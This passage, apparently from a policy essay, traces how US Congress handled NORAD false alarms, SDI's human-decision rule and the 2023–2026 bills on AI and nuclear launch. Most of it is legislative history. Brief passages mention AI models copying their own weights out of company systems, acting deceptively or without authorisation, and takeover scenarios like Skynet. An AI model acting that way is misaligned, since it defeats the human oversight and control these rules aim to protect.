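The hearings had another obvious cause besides *WarGames*. In the summer of 1983 the FBI caught the "414s", a group of young people from Milwaukee who had broken into dozens of computers, including one at the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory. One of them, 17-year-old Neal Patrick, testified at the September hearing. A subcommittee that shows a film clip has usually already decided to hold the hearing, so the clip is better evidence of how members explained the problem than of why they took it up. Members could illustrate the threat with a widely recognised film, and the break-ins gave them a reason to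 think it was real. The film's influence probably can't be separated from that of the break-ins, which newspapers covered so heavily partly because they resembled the film.

Congress, like Reagan, responded to the hacking in *WarGames* but not to the computer that nearly launches nuclear missiles. Only the hacking had a real counterpart in the summer of 1983, when teenagers were caught breaking into computer systems. The Soviet false alarm that Stanislav Petrov handled that September would have made a better argument about the dangers of nuclear warning systems, but it was still secret.

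### False alarms without a film

Three years before *WarGames*, Congress had already investigated NORAD's computers, and its reason was that they had failed.

On 9 November 1979, NORAD's displays showed a mass Soviet missile attack. According to the National Security Archive, which publishes declassified documents, a telephone call about the attack woke Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, and he was about to call Carter when he learned that the alarm was false. Someone had accidentally fed simulated attack data into the live warning system.

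The next alarm began at 2:26 a.m. on 3 June 1980. A display at Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the nuclear bombers and land-based missiles, showed two submarine-launched missiles heading for the United States, and 18 seconds later it showed more. SAC telephoned NORAD, which had no sign of a launch, but bomber crews still ran to their aircraft and started the engines. The display cleared, then showed incoming land-based missiles. Later, the Pentagon's command centre received different indications of an attack.

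On 20 June the chairman of the Senate Armed Services Committee asked Senators Gary Hart, a Democrat, and Barry Goldwater, a Republican, to find out what had happened. In *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (1980), they traced the fault to a single chip in the equipment that sent NORAD's messages to the other command posts. NORAD checked its lines by constantly sending a message in the same format as a real attack report, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. The faulty chip changed some of the zeros to 2s at random. On 6 June, NORAD deliberately reproduced the error to locate the fault, and SAC's crews started their engines again.

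Officers at all the command posts concluded within minutes that the data were wrong, because the satellites and radars had detected nothing, the numbers on the screens did not follow the pattern of an attack, and different command posts were seeing different numbers. Hart and Goldwater judged that the United States had in no way come close to nuclear war and that people had corrected the electronic failure.

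The senators' figures suggest that the officers found it easy to be sceptical because they saw false indications every day and had learned to check them. In 1979, crews held 1,544 routine conferences about sensor readings that turned out not to involve a threatening launch or came from changes to the sensors, and another 78 about possible threats to North America. Only four incidents in 1979 and the first half of 1980 led to a threat assessment conference, the next stage, which brought in more senior officers. None reached the last stage, which would have included the president. The random 2s were also unusually unconvincing as signs of an attack. The simulated data of November 1979 looked far more realistic because someone had written them to resemble one.

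Hart and Goldwater were less satisfied with what happened after the officers recognised the error. The Pentagon's duty officer called the threat assessment conference on 3 June largely to end the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no attack. But an airborne command post in the Pacific took off as part of the conference's checklist, after NORAD's commander had confirmed that there was no threat. The senators asked whether crews could have dealt with a real attack that followed false data, and whether checklists could ever cover such a situation.

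The fixes were mostly small and specific. NORAD added software to check that each outgoing message matched the data that went into it. It installed a display of what it was sending to the other command posts, which its own staff could not see before. It also stopped testing the lines with a message formatted like an attack report. In September 1980 it opened a separate facility where engineers could test software away from the live system, a change directly relevant to the 1979 alarm.

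One fix changed the instructions for SAC's duty officer, who had been told to alert the bomber force upon any indication of an attack. In most conditions, the officer now first had to compare NORAD's data with data straight from the sensors. SAC adopted this short rule against trusting a single machine output within months. The rule counts against the idea that policymakers prefer launch rules because nothing else can be stated as simply. Few people outside the field have heard of it, perhaps because it was an order inside one military command.

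Hart and Goldwater regarded human control as an existing fact, observing that only trained personnel could direct any action in response to a warning, and did not propose a law requiring a human decision. Their recommendations dealt with management and purchasing. They wanted one commander to manage the warning system's resources, which four Air Force commands then shared, and they wanted the people who assess an attack to remain separate from those who respond to it. They also recommended exempting warning computers from the rules the armed forces followed when buying payroll computers, complaining that equipment bought under those rules was usually obsolete before it entered service.

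The House inquiry was conducted by the Government Operations Committee, whose chairman, Jack Brooks, had written the purchasing law that the senators blamed. Brooks asked Congress's auditors, then called the General Accounting Office (GAO), to investigate. Among other things, GAO examined whether the law had contributed to the failures. Its report, *NORAD's Missile Warning System*, attributed them to poor management and an attempt to adapt inadequate computers to NORAD's needs. GAO's *Missile System Review* (1981), a statement published on the first day of the committee's hearings, explained that the Joint Chiefs had begun a programme in 1970 to standardise computers across the military's commands, and that NORAD had concluded the planned machines would not be good enough for its work. The hearings lasted two days in May 1981, and the printed record, the House Committee on Government Operations'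 *Failures of the North American Aerospace Defense Command's (NORAD) attack warning system* (1981), fills 440 pages.

Public reassurance did not end the scrutiny, although Edelman's theory would suggest that it should have. GAO testified on the warning system again in September 1985 (GAO, 1985). By then NORAD had backup systems, but it was still using incompatible computers, and its central command centre would not have an uninterruptible power supply until that November.

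These inquiries show that Congress could take up the less visible risks without a film prompting it. In both years the warning system showed people false information, and in June 1980 SAC sent crews to their aircraft because of it. But it took actual failures that the public knew about to bring about the inquiries. They also took place before the best-known takeover films, so they can't show whether a Congress familiar with Skynet would have asked different questions about the same chip failure.

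### A human decision for missile defences

In December 1987 Congress passed a rule on human decisions in defences against nuclear missiles. Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), which critics called "Star Wars", was exploring weapons that could destroy Soviet missiles in flight. Section 224 of the *National Defense Authorization Act* for fiscal years 1988 and 1989, titled "SDI architecture to require human decision making", forbids federal agencies to plan, fund or otherwise support certain command systems for these defences. According to the summary in *Title 10* of the U.S. Code, the ban covers systems that would let these defences fire on missiles in the boost or post-boost phase, the first minutes of flight, "except by affirmative human decision at an appropriate level of authority".

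This provision has the same form as a launch-authority rule, but it is not one in the sense used here, since most of the planned defences would have fired lasers or interceptors rather than nuclear weapons. It passed decades before the recent interest in AI. Like the phrase "in the loop", it does not specify what the person has to know or how long they must have. It also does not name who must decide. A missile's boost phase lasts only about three to five minutes, so an officer might comply by approving whatever the computer recommended. An officer might even claim to comply by switching the system to automatic in a crisis, although the word "affirmative" makes that reading doubtful.

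The statute gives no reasons for the prohibition, and the U.S. Code does not name a sponsor. The public dispute over SDI suggests what some members had in mind. According to newspaper reports, officials told a Senate hearing in April 1984 that the system might have to react too quickly for anyone to consult the president. Senator Paul Tsongas suggested running R2-D2, the robot from *Star Wars*, for president, and asked whether anyone had told Reagan that he was out of the decision. Senator Joseph Biden pressed the officials on the consequences of a mistake. The science fiction reference was a joke, but the senators were reacting to a timetable that the programme's own officials had described. The hearing took place three years before section 224, so it is evidence of a concern in Congress, not of what the section's sponsors said.

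Experts were also arguing about whether anyone could write reliable software for such a system. The computer scientist David Parnas had resigned from an SDI advisory panel in 1985 because he believed nobody could. The Heritage Foundation's *Meeting the Challenge of SDI Battle Management* replied that such critics wrongly imagined a single enormous program on one central computer. It argued that many small computers, on satellites and in command centres, could share the work, so that one failure would not bring down the whole defence. A member of Congress who had followed this dispute could have supported section 224 out of ordinary distrust of untested software, without having seen any of the films.

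The rule does not seem to have reduced support for SDI much at the time. According to the White House statement on the act (Reagan Library, 1987), the act allowed $3.9 billion for the programme, up from $3.6 billion, though the White House expected delays to some experiments. The United States never deployed the boost-phase defences that the section was written for. The rule may yet matter, because the U.S. Code also contains a 2017 instruction to develop, subject to funding, space-based interceptors that can hit missiles in that phase. Such a defence would put the requirement for a human decision under real pressure of a kind that a rule about launching nuclear weapons has seldom faced.

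### *Mission: Impossible* and the 2023 executive order

Forty years after Reagan saw *WarGames*, President Biden watched *Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning Part One* (2023) at Camp David. In the film, an AI called the Entity escapes human control. Bruce Reed, Biden's deputy chief of staff, watched it with him and told the Associated Press that if Biden had not already been concerned about AI, the film gave him plenty more to worry about. The interview appeared around 30 October 2023, when Biden signed a wide-ranging executive order on AI, and many headlines linked the film to the order.

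Reed's remark is first-hand testimony, but it is weaker than the headlines made it sound, because he described a concern that Biden already had. In the same interview, he said Biden had seen fake AI images of himself and his dog, and had heard how software could clone a voice from a few seconds of speech. On 21 July 2023, nine days after the film opened in American cinemas, the White House announced that it was already developing an executive order, which also suggests that the concern predated the film. Reed did not describe Biden asking an official to do anything because of the film, whereas Reagan had put a question to Vessey.

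The order's contents do not suggest a concern with machines taking over nuclear weapons either. Companies training the most powerful models had to report on them to the government and share the results of safety tests. Other provisions dealt with labelling AI-generated content, dangerous biological materials, civil rights and jobs. President Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

The order has one indirect link to nuclear weapons. It called for a separate memorandum on AI and national security, and a framework that accompanied the memorandum in October 2024 barred agencies from using AI to remove the human in the loop from nuclear decisions. This rule is weak evidence that the Entity influenced nuclear policy, because the Pentagon had already made the same commitment in its Nuclear Posture Review of October 2022, months before the film came out.

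The film is also a poor example of the takeover image. In its opening scene, the Entity makes a Russian submarine's crew believe that an enemy vessel has fired on them. A human is still in the loop: the captain orders a torpedo launch, and the torpedo comes back and sinks the submarine. If this scene influenced Biden at all, it should have made him worry about false information, and the order's provisions on labelling synthetic content would fit that worry better than a launch rule. The sequel does show the Entity seizing the world's nuclear arsenals, but it was released in 2025, after Biden had left office.

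### *A House of Dynamite*

In Kathryn Bigelow's *A House of Dynamite* (2025), sensors pick up a single missile of unknown origin heading for Chicago, and officials have less than 20 minutes to work out who fired it. Two American interceptors fail to stop it. With an officer offering him a book of strike options, the president has to decide whether to retaliate before anyone knows who was responsible. The danger comes from missing information and too little time, not from a rogue machine. The film reached a very large audience on Netflix. If vivid films direct officials' attention, this one should have directed it to how little time a president has to decide.

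The official reaction on record was about the interceptors. Bloomberg obtained an internal memo from the Pentagon's Missile Defense Agency, dated 16 October 2025, that prepared the agency's leaders for questions about the film. In the film, officials put the chance of an interception at 61%, and the defence secretary compares it to a coin toss. The agency countered in the memo that the real interceptors had hit their targets in every test for more than a decade. That streak consisted of four tests. Across all intercept tests since 1999, the success rate was a little over half, close to the film's 61%. The film's screenwriter, Noah Oppenheim, publicly disagreed with the agency.

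The memo shows that officials noticed the film and felt a need to answer it, but not that the film changed policy. The Missile Defense Agency was defending a programme it already ran, and Trump had ordered a much larger missile shield, later named Golden Dome, in January 2025, nine months before the film appeared. The agency probably responded to the film's treatment of interceptors because it builds them and has no say over how long a president gets to decide.

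## What American bills and laws cover

Congress has passed one law about AI and nuclear weapons, which bans nothing. Stronger proposals from 2023 and 2026 would forbid the use of AI to launch nuclear weapons, but none appears to have become law by early December 2026. The details of these texts matter more for the critics' claim than their titles, because some apparent launch rules also cover other activities, while exemptions in some texts that seem broad could exclude the software that warns of an attack.

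### The 2023 bill

In spring 2023 Senator Ed Markey and Representatives Ted Lieu, Don Beyer and Ken Buck introduced matching Senate and House bills. In *Lawmakers Propose Bicameral Block Nuclear Launch by Autonomous AI Act*, Edwards (2023) described a bipartisan effort to prevent AI from making nuclear launch decisions. Five Republicans and 20 Democrats co-sponsored the House version, according to the entry *Block Nuclear Launch by Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Act* in the American Institute of Physics (AIP) list of bills.

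The *Block Nuclear Launch by Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Act of 2023* (U.S. Senate, 2023) would have barred federal agencies from spending money to launch a nuclear weapon, or to select or engage targets for such a launch, using an autonomous weapons system without "meaningful human control."

The bill takes its definition of an autonomous weapons system from the Pentagon's 2012 directive, which describes a system that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. It defines meaningful human control as human control of the selection and engagement of targets, and of the time, location and manner of use. This standard covers more than who gives the order. A president who ordered retaliation but let the weapons system choose which silos to hit, and when, would not meet it.

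However, the ban applies only to weapons systems. Agencies could still pay for planning software that proposes targets for the options in the president's briefcase, because that software cannot engage a target. The definition of control also does not cover what the human knows. In scenario B, the president controls the targets, time, location and manner of the attack but mistakenly believes an enemy has attacked first.

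The bill opens with nine findings that its sponsors offered as justification. Most cite earlier documents on autonomous weapons, the law of war or nuclear policy. One quotes Human Rights Watch and a Harvard Law School clinic, who argued that robots lack compassion and mercy. This is the closest the findings come to describing a frightening machine, but the two groups were worried about machines that governments choose to use, not ones that seize control. Another finding quotes a national commission on AI, which urged the United States to affirm "existing U.S. policy" that only humans can authorise nuclear use. The sponsors therefore knew that they were largely writing existing policy into law. This supports the explanation that nuclear rules took their wording from earlier texts, although it doesn't explain why the sponsors acted when they did, five months after the release of ChatGPT.

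Two of the bill's findings quote commitments, from the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review and a 2023 State Department declaration, to keep humans involved in actions critical to informing and executing nuclear decisions. The ban itself does not mention informing, so the drafters turned only the narrower part of these commitments into a rule, as the critics would expect. The bill never passed, and AGORA, a database of AI legislation, lists it as defunct in its entry *Block Nuclear Launch by Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Act* (2023).

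### Section 1638

Markey and Lieu had more success with a softer text, section 1638 of the defence act for fiscal year 2025. The first of its two parts, according to the copy in AGORA's *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638*, is a "sense of Congress", an opinion without legal force. It welcomes the considered use of AI to make strategic communications and early-warning networks more secure, to reduce collateral damage through more efficient planning, and to help engineers maintain weapons by modelling how they function. It also calls for particular care that AI does not make the country's most critical strategic assets easier to compromise.

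The second part states that, as a matter of policy, AI "should not compromise the integrity of nuclear safeguards", whether in the functioning of weapons systems, the validation of communications from command authorities, or the principle that carrying out the president's nuclear decisions requires positive human actions.

The clause on communications concerns the reliability only of information that travels down the chain of command. Launch crews validate these communications by checking the codes in an order. An AI tool that helped someone forge an order or weakened the check would go against the policy. The clause doesn't cover the warnings and intelligence that travel up to the president, where the errors in scenarios B and C occur.

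The clause on human actions also differs slightly from a rule about launch authority. It protects the role of the people who carry out a launch decision, on the assumption that the president makes it. The scenario it addresses is closer to the opening of *WarGames*, where a computer replaces the missile officers, than to Skynet.

AGORA's summary describes the section as requiring that AI not compromise nuclear safeguards. But the text uses "should," includes no spending ban, and requires no tests or reports to Congress, so Congress would have little to enforce if an administration ignored it.

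Encode, an advocacy group that works on AI policy, takes much of the credit for the AI and nuclear weapons policy in the FY2025 NDAA. It says in *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA* that it led a coalition of former defence officials, arms control experts, AI safety researchers and others, who worked with the staff of both armed services committees. It names Markey, Lieu and Representative Sara Jacobs as its champions in Congress. Encode has an interest in overstating its role, but its story fits Kingdon's account of specialists who have a solution ready when a policy window opens.

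The story also suggests how the takeover image could have reached the statute, since some AI safety researchers worry about machines escaping human control. If they brought that worry to Congress, the resulting text combines a launch ban with approval of AI in several supporting roles. It refers to strengthening the *security* of early-warning networks, which is narrower than Encode's reading that it allows AI in early warning. Keeping intruders out of a network is a much safer job for AI than judging whether a flash of heat is a missile.

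### Five bills in twelve weeks

Between 17 March and 8 June 2026, Democratic senators introduced five bills on military AI. Senator Elissa Slotkin's was the first and simplest. According to the summary *AI Guardrails Act* (Office of Senator Elissa Slotkin, 2026), it would ban the Pentagon from using AI to launch or detonate nuclear weapons, to conduct mass surveillance at home, or to kill with autonomous weapons without human involvement. The nuclear provision deals only with launch authority. The summary justifies it on the principle that some decisions should stay with humans "regardless of the merits of AI-enabled decision-making", which implies that a machine should not decide even if its judgement is better than the president's.

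Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026) would ban using AI to select nuclear targets or to carry out a launch or detonation. Unlike the 2023 bill, it does not limit the targeting ban to weapons systems, so it could also stop planning software from choosing targets for the president's strike options. Lawyers would still have to settle whether a program "selects" a target when it only ranks candidates for a human planner.

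Much of Gillibrand's bill deals with what it calls high-consequence applications of AI, for which it would require safeguards against automation bias. Before the Pentagon put one into operation, a very senior official would have to confirm in writing that it had undergone realistic testing, under hostile conditions where feasible. The Pentagon would also have to document the application's known limitations and the ways it could fail. The people accountable for using it would need training in those failures, access to the basis for its important outputs where technically feasible, a practical way to override it, and a procedure for reporting doubts to their superiors.

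It is less clear that they would apply to nuclear warning. The bill's definition of a high-consequence application mentions "any use relating to nuclear command, control, and communications", as well as decision support in time-sensitive operations. But a use counts only if the secretary of defense designates it, and the only nuclear uses the secretary *must* designate are targeting and launch, which another section bans anyway. Warning software might qualify only under a catch-all category for systems whose failure could cause deaths or strategic surprise. A secretary who did not want the extra scrutiny could probably avoid it.

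The same bill comes closest to the full takeover image in its rules for contractors. A company supplying the Pentagon with the most advanced models would have to report within 72 hours if a model tried to copy its own weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) out of the company's systems. It would have seven days to report deceptive behaviour or unauthorised autonomous action that it had not already disclosed. The 72-hour deadline also covers poisoned training data. The reporting rule that Gillibrand's drafters wrote for AI that escapes control would also help against information degradation.

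Senator Mark Kelly's *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026), written with Representative Suhas Subramanyam, does not mention nuclear weapons, but it might do more in scenario B than a launch ban would. It defines ultimate human responsibility as a commander's or operator's ability to exercise "informed human agency". Operators would have to receive enough information about a system's status and decision logic to understand and oversee it. They would be tested regularly on identifying targets and assessing threats by hand, so that they could manage without the machine. They could also report a poor interface without fear of reprisal. The bill covers AI capabilities as well as autonomous weapons, but its central phrase concerns the use of force, and the Pentagon could argue that a program that only reports incoming missiles does not use force.

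Senator Adam Schiff's bill, the *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026), restores the wording that the 2023 ban left out. It would forbid any use of AI that removes a human from the decision-making chain for actions critical to "informing and executing decisions by the President", including decisions to begin or end the use of nuclear weapons. The Pentagon could not send an AI warning to the president without going through an officer, though the officer could still believe the warning and pass it on.

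Schiff's bill also refers more directly than the other four to decision compression and automation bias. It permits but does not require the Pentagon to test how operators respond, to ensure that they have enough time to exercise judgement and can reject a recommendation. The tests would apply only to autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons that use AI in targeting or in recommending courses of action, so they would not cover an infrared satellite.

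The *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026) was the bill that mattered most, because it was written by Chris Coons, the senior Democrat on the Senate's defence appropriations subcommittee, and Jack Reed, the senior Democrat on its Armed Services Committee. The bill would make it Pentagon policy to "maximize" the use of AI under rigorous human oversight. It would ban AI from the decision to initiate a nuclear launch unless another statute allowed it. It also sets out detailed reviews and tests, including tests against possible enemy interference and monitoring for changes in the data a system receives.

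Those provisions could help in scenarios B and C, but the bill exempts autonomous and semi-autonomous systems "that are not weapon systems" from the policy and the reviews. The testing rules don't cover these systems either, because they apply only to systems under the policy. A warning program that classifies a launch and alerts an officer is arguably semi-autonomous and certainly not a weapon, so it may be exempt. But another passage suggests that such a program might be covered, because it sorts AI capabilities as well as weapons by risk and puts those whose failure would severely affect their mission in the higher-risk group. The launch ban is not ambiguous in this way because the exemption does not apply to it.

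### The Senate committee's text

On 10 June the Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the defence act for fiscal year 2027, with a vote of 18 to 9 (Breaking Defense, 2026). According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the draft largely follows the Coons–Reed bill and includes substantial parts of the Kelly–Subramanyam bill. The committee's Republican majority accepted this language into the basic text. Slotkin had told NOTUS that she expected her own legislation to be included as well (*Lawmakers Move to Draw Red Lines Around the Pentagon's Use of AI*).

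The draft bans the use of AI or autonomy for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon", but omits Gillibrand's ban on nuclear targeting. The Arms Control Association traces the launch ban to the 2023 bill. That bill also covered target selection, though only by weapons systems, so the committee left out part of it too.

This omission is a small test of whether policymakers favour launch rules because they fit in one sentence or because they disrupt little. A ban on AI targeting is just as short, so it should have done equally well if brevity were the reason. The outcome better fits the second explanation, since a targeting ban might interfere with the military's planning software. But this is only one case, and Gillibrand introduced the bill just eight days before the committee finished, so the committee may have had too little time to consider it.

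Besides the ban, the committee's text would write the Pentagon's existing review of autonomous weapons into law and add testing standards. Systems would need fail-safes that let humans take manual control, and would have to record how they selected targets. A new repository would collect system failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. Kelly's version, modelled on aviation safety reporting, would also collect failures in the interaction between humans and machines. Such a record could show how often operators accept bad advice, if someone recognises and reports the cases.

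The committee assigned the testing to the Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation. The Pentagon had asked Congress to cut that office's budget by two-thirds, according to the same report. Unlike a launch ban, which needs almost no staff, the testing rules would achieve little without people to run the tests.

The act has moved slowly since June. On 14 July, senators voted 50 to 46 to open debate on it, short of the 60 votes needed, according to LegiScan's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026). Cooper and Burke (2026) report in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* that by mid-October the full House had passed its version, while the Senate's had passed only in committee. The act was still unfinished a week later, when the Center for American Progress, in *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails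 on Military Use of AI* (2026), urged lawmakers to put AI safeguards in it. It appears to be unfinished in early December too, so the two chambers could still change or remove the AI provisions when they reconcile their versions.

### The three scenarios under each text

The table takes scenario A in its delegated form, in which a government lets software decide to launch.

| Text | Scenario A: machine orders a launch | Scenario B: false warning | Scenario C: corrupted intelligence |
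|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 bill | Forbidden, through a ban on spending | Untouched | Untouched |
| Section 1638 (in force) | Against stated policy, but not banned | Untouched, apart from a general call for care | Untouched, unless the forgery is of an American order |
| Slotkin | Forbidden | Untouched | Untouched |
| Gillibrand | Forbidden, along with AI targeting | Testing, training and senior approval required, if the secretary designates warning software | Same, if designated; contractors must report poisoned data |
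| Kelly–Subramanyam | Not named; commanders must keep responsibility for the use of force | Training and clear information required, if the rules extend to warning software | Same condition; failures go into a repository |
| Schiff | Forbidden | A human must stay in the warning chain, but may believe the warning | A human must stay in the chain; no check on the evidence |
| Coons–Reed | Forbidden | Testing required, unless the exemption for non-weapons applies | Same |
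| Senate committee | Forbidden | Testing and incident records might apply | Same |

Six of the eight texts would forbid scenario A outright. None clearly forbids or prevents scenario B or C, and none would give the president more time to decide. The critics are largely right that provisions mentioning nuclear weapons concentrate on launch authority. The 2026 bills also address less visible risks, with several pages on training, testing, spoofed data and human judgement, but their drafters wrote these mainly with conventional weapons in mind. An officer supervising a drone might therefore be better protected against a misleading screen than an officer watching for nuclear missiles.

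The bans would also do little about the other form of scenario A, in which software gains control that nobody gave it. They restrict what the Pentagon may do with AI, but a Pentagon that obeyed them could still lose control of a system. Cybersecurity tests, working off-switches and reports of models that act without permission would help more. A legislator worried about a literal Skynet should care most about those provisions, which receive less attention than the launch ban.

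A launch ban is useful even though it is narrow. The Pentagon's existing commitment to human control is a policy, which a president can change alone, as Trump did with Biden's executive order on AI. Undoing a statutory ban would take another act of Congress, or at least a public fight over how to interpret it.

### Laws about false alarms and decision time

The strongest evidence against the critics is a provision that does not mention AI. Section 1644 of the defence act for fiscal year 2022 ordered an independent review of the safety, security and reliability of nuclear weapons, NC3 and the systems that warn of an attack. Congress modelled this fail-safe review on one that Jeane Kirkpatrick, a former ambassador to the United Nations, had led in the early 1990s. The reviewers had to consider how to strengthen safeguards, make digital technology more secure, and prevent unauthorised or inadvertent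 nuclear use, including use caused by accident, misinterpretation or miscalculation.

The review covers scenario B more directly than any of the AI bills do, because a president who retaliates against a missile attack that never happened has misinterpreted the evidence. It also covers a machine takeover, as one kind of unauthorised use. But it was a one-time study, and it could only recommend changes. Congress also did not aim it specifically at AI, so the reviewers could have met its terms while saying little about how officers respond to machine advice.

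The fiscal 2019 act contains a similar provision, which ordered a study of presidential decision time. Both provisions became law before the 2023 launch bill, so Congress took up decision compression and false warning before it took up launches by AI. Both provisions asked experts to investigate, whereas for scenario A legislators have mostly proposed bans. The difference may reflect a fixation on machines, but it may also reflect how much legislators already know. They can ban an AI launch without learning anything new, but they would need expert advice to decide how many minutes a president should have or how many false alarms are tolerable.

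Provisions on the less visible risks became more common and more extensive in the bills after 2023, which suggests that launch rules did not displace work on those risks. The 2023 text has nothing on training or testing, which most of the 2026 bills cover at length. Gillibrand, Schiff, and Coons and Reed all combined a launch ban with rules on human judgement, so one kind of provision did not displace the other. Bills are a weak measure of effort, though, because adding a page takes little work. The proposed cut to the testing office matters more, but nothing in the record links it to launch rules.

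### The sponsors' reasons and the Anthropic dispute

The sponsors' fullest statements don't mention a film or a machine that turns on its makers. *Responsible Artificial Intelligence in Defense Act of 2026* (Office of Senator Chris Coons, 2026), a summary of the Coons–Reed bill, starts with the need to keep up with China and Russia, then covers the care that an unfamiliar technology requires and the danger of surveillance at home. Slotkin's summary bases the nuclear ban on the weapons' destructive power. Small Wars Journal's *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure 'ultimate human responsibility'* (2026) puts Kelly's measure in the context of the rapid spread of AI in the wars in Iran and Ukraine. Senators seldom credit a film for a bill even when one has influenced them, so these statements don't rule out the influence of fiction. But they don't give the critics the kind of direct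 evidence that Kaplan found of *WarGames* influencing Reagan.

A dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon is a better-documented cause of the rush of bills in 2026. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, was concerned about how the government was using its technology, particularly for domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. According to BGR's *This New AI Bill Would Do More Than Just Ban Surveilling Americans*, the Pentagon replied that its guidelines already prohibited mass surveillance and autonomous decisions to kill. Anthropic thought the guidelines had loopholes. The Pentagon then labelled the company a supply-chain risk, ended its contract and told all federal agencies to cut ties with it, and Anthropic sued.

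The timing is consistent with the bills being a response to the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. In *Gillibrand Statement On Secretary Hegseth's Rejection Of AI Guardrails* (Office of Senator Kirsten Gillibrand, 2026), issued on 27 February after reports that the Pentagon had threatened the company, Gillibrand objected to the use of Anthropic's model for autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. Slotkin's bill came 18 days later, and Gillibrand introduced her own three months after the statement. *Ranking Members Coons, Reed introduce bill to require human safeguards* (Office of Senator Chris Coons, 2026) presents the two senators' bill as following the Pentagon's attempts to "blacklist" AI companies that insisted on safeguards. A week after the committee vote, Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026) gave the same explanation in its headline,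 although "killer robots" suggests that fiction still supplied some of the vocabulary.

Two of Slotkin's three bans, on surveillance and autonomous killing, match the subjects of the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon. The third, on nuclear launch, matches nothing in BGR's account of that dispute. The dispute can therefore explain why senators were writing AI bills that spring, but not why nearly all of them added a nuclear clause.

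The simplest explanation for the nuclear clause is that senators listing things AI must never do could add it without starting a new argument. Members of both parties had supported a launch ban in 2023, the 2025 act had already endorsed the principle, and the Pentagon claimed to follow it. The takeover image may have helped make the ban popular and an obvious item to add, but the bills contain no evidence of that.

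Wider tensions between Congress and the Pentagon probably contributed. In *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA*, Field (2026) interprets both chambers' versions of the act as efforts to check the Pentagon's power over policy after disputes over the Iran war and the dismissal of senior officers. Rules on AI would be another such check, which could help explain why the Senate committee moved from the statement of policy in section 1638 to a binding ban, even though the danger of an AI launch had not obviously grown much in 18 months.

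Concern about automation bias can also lead people to ask for strict limits on AI in nuclear command. *The Charge of the Silicon Brigade* (Getto, 2026), a commentary on the dispute, argues that officers tend to defer to machines and that a modern Petrov might face dozens of confident alerts at once. Getto praises Slotkin's proposal and asks Congress to build on it by requiring systems to explain their recommendations and by keeping AI entirely out of nuclear command and control. This exclusion would go well beyond a launch ban, because it would also remove AI from the warning systems in scenario B. No senator's bill goes that far, and the sense of Congress in section 1638 welcomes AI in early-warning networks.

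## What hearings, official speech and news coverage emphasise

The critics say the takeover image dominates public discussion as well as law. Researchers can test this through content analysis, which counts how often particular words or themes appear in hearings, speeches and headlines.

### How content analysis works

The researcher first chooses a sample, such as every speech about AI in a parliament over ten years, and a unit to count, such as the speech or the sentence. A codebook then lists the categories, with rules for borderline cases. Coders, who may be people or language models, assign each unit to one or more categories.

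*Meeting the Coming Wave* (2026) applied this method to speeches about AI and work in 33 parliaments. Its categories, such as threat and opportunity, came from theory, and human coders refined them on difficult cases in several languages. A language model then coded the speeches without access to the speaker's party or the study's hypotheses. One speech could count as both threat and opportunity, so the shares can add up to more than 100%. A similar study of AI risks could therefore find high shares for both machine takeover and other risks.

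*Concept Navigation and Classification via Open-Source Large Language Model Processing* (2025) coded parliamentary speeches about AI one sentence at a time. Coding by sentence can favour vivid stories, because a coder would recognise "Skynet" at once but could easily miss scenario C, which takes several sentences to explain.

Rare themes cause another problem, because they make coders look more reliable than they are. Suppose two coders each mark 10 of 100 speeches as mentioning takeover, and they agree on 90 speeches overall. Random marking at the same rate would produce agreement on about 82, since 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.82. Cohen's kappa, a common measure of reliability, corrects for this:

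(0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.44.

A kappa of 1 would mean perfect agreement, so 90% agreement is much less impressive than it sounds.

As in Baumgartner and Jones's work, even a reliable count can't prove that talk influenced policy, because the policy may have changed the talk. Simple counts also give a warning, a denial and a joke the same weight, and they leave out closed hearings.

### Hearings and legislative reports

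No published study appears to have measured how often congressional hearings on nuclear forces address shortened decision times, automation bias and degraded information. The critics' claim about these hearings therefore rests on impressions, and the closest studies cover AI policy in general.

Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, analysed about 15 hours of testimony from six hearings on AI oversight that a Senate Judiciary subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024. The ideas that stood out were that AI will bring tremendous benefits, that its development is inevitable, and that American companies are building technology that serves the country's values and interests. Senators sometimes raised extreme dangers. The subcommittee's chair, Richard Blumenthal, thought "superhuman AI" might be only a couple of years away, but he also doubted that anyone would pause development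 and compared the situation to a gold rush. Leach thinks the hearings neglected present harms, such as automated scams and environmental damage, and blames this on the technology industry's optimism rather than on fear of machines.

This is weak evidence against the idea that the takeover image dominates congressional discussion of AI. Leach was looking for ideas that rely on visions of progress or on the industry's view of the public interest, and did not measure how often each theme came up, so talk of takeover could have been frequent without becoming one of the three themes. None of the six hearings was about defence, and two dealt with journalism and election deepfakes.

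*Regulating AI* (2026) measured how often reports by American state legislative committees mentioned different AI risks. Cyberattacks, weapons or mass harm appeared in 13% of the reports, compared with 57% of a sample of research papers, mostly on how people interact with computers. Misinformation appeared in 44% of the reports and 46% of the papers. State legislators thus wrote about misinformation far more often than about catastrophe, the reverse of what critics of the takeover image would predict. However, states have no nuclear weapons to regulate, and the misinformation in these reports is probably the kind that misleads voters and consumers, not false data on a watch officer's screen.

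### Robots in the news

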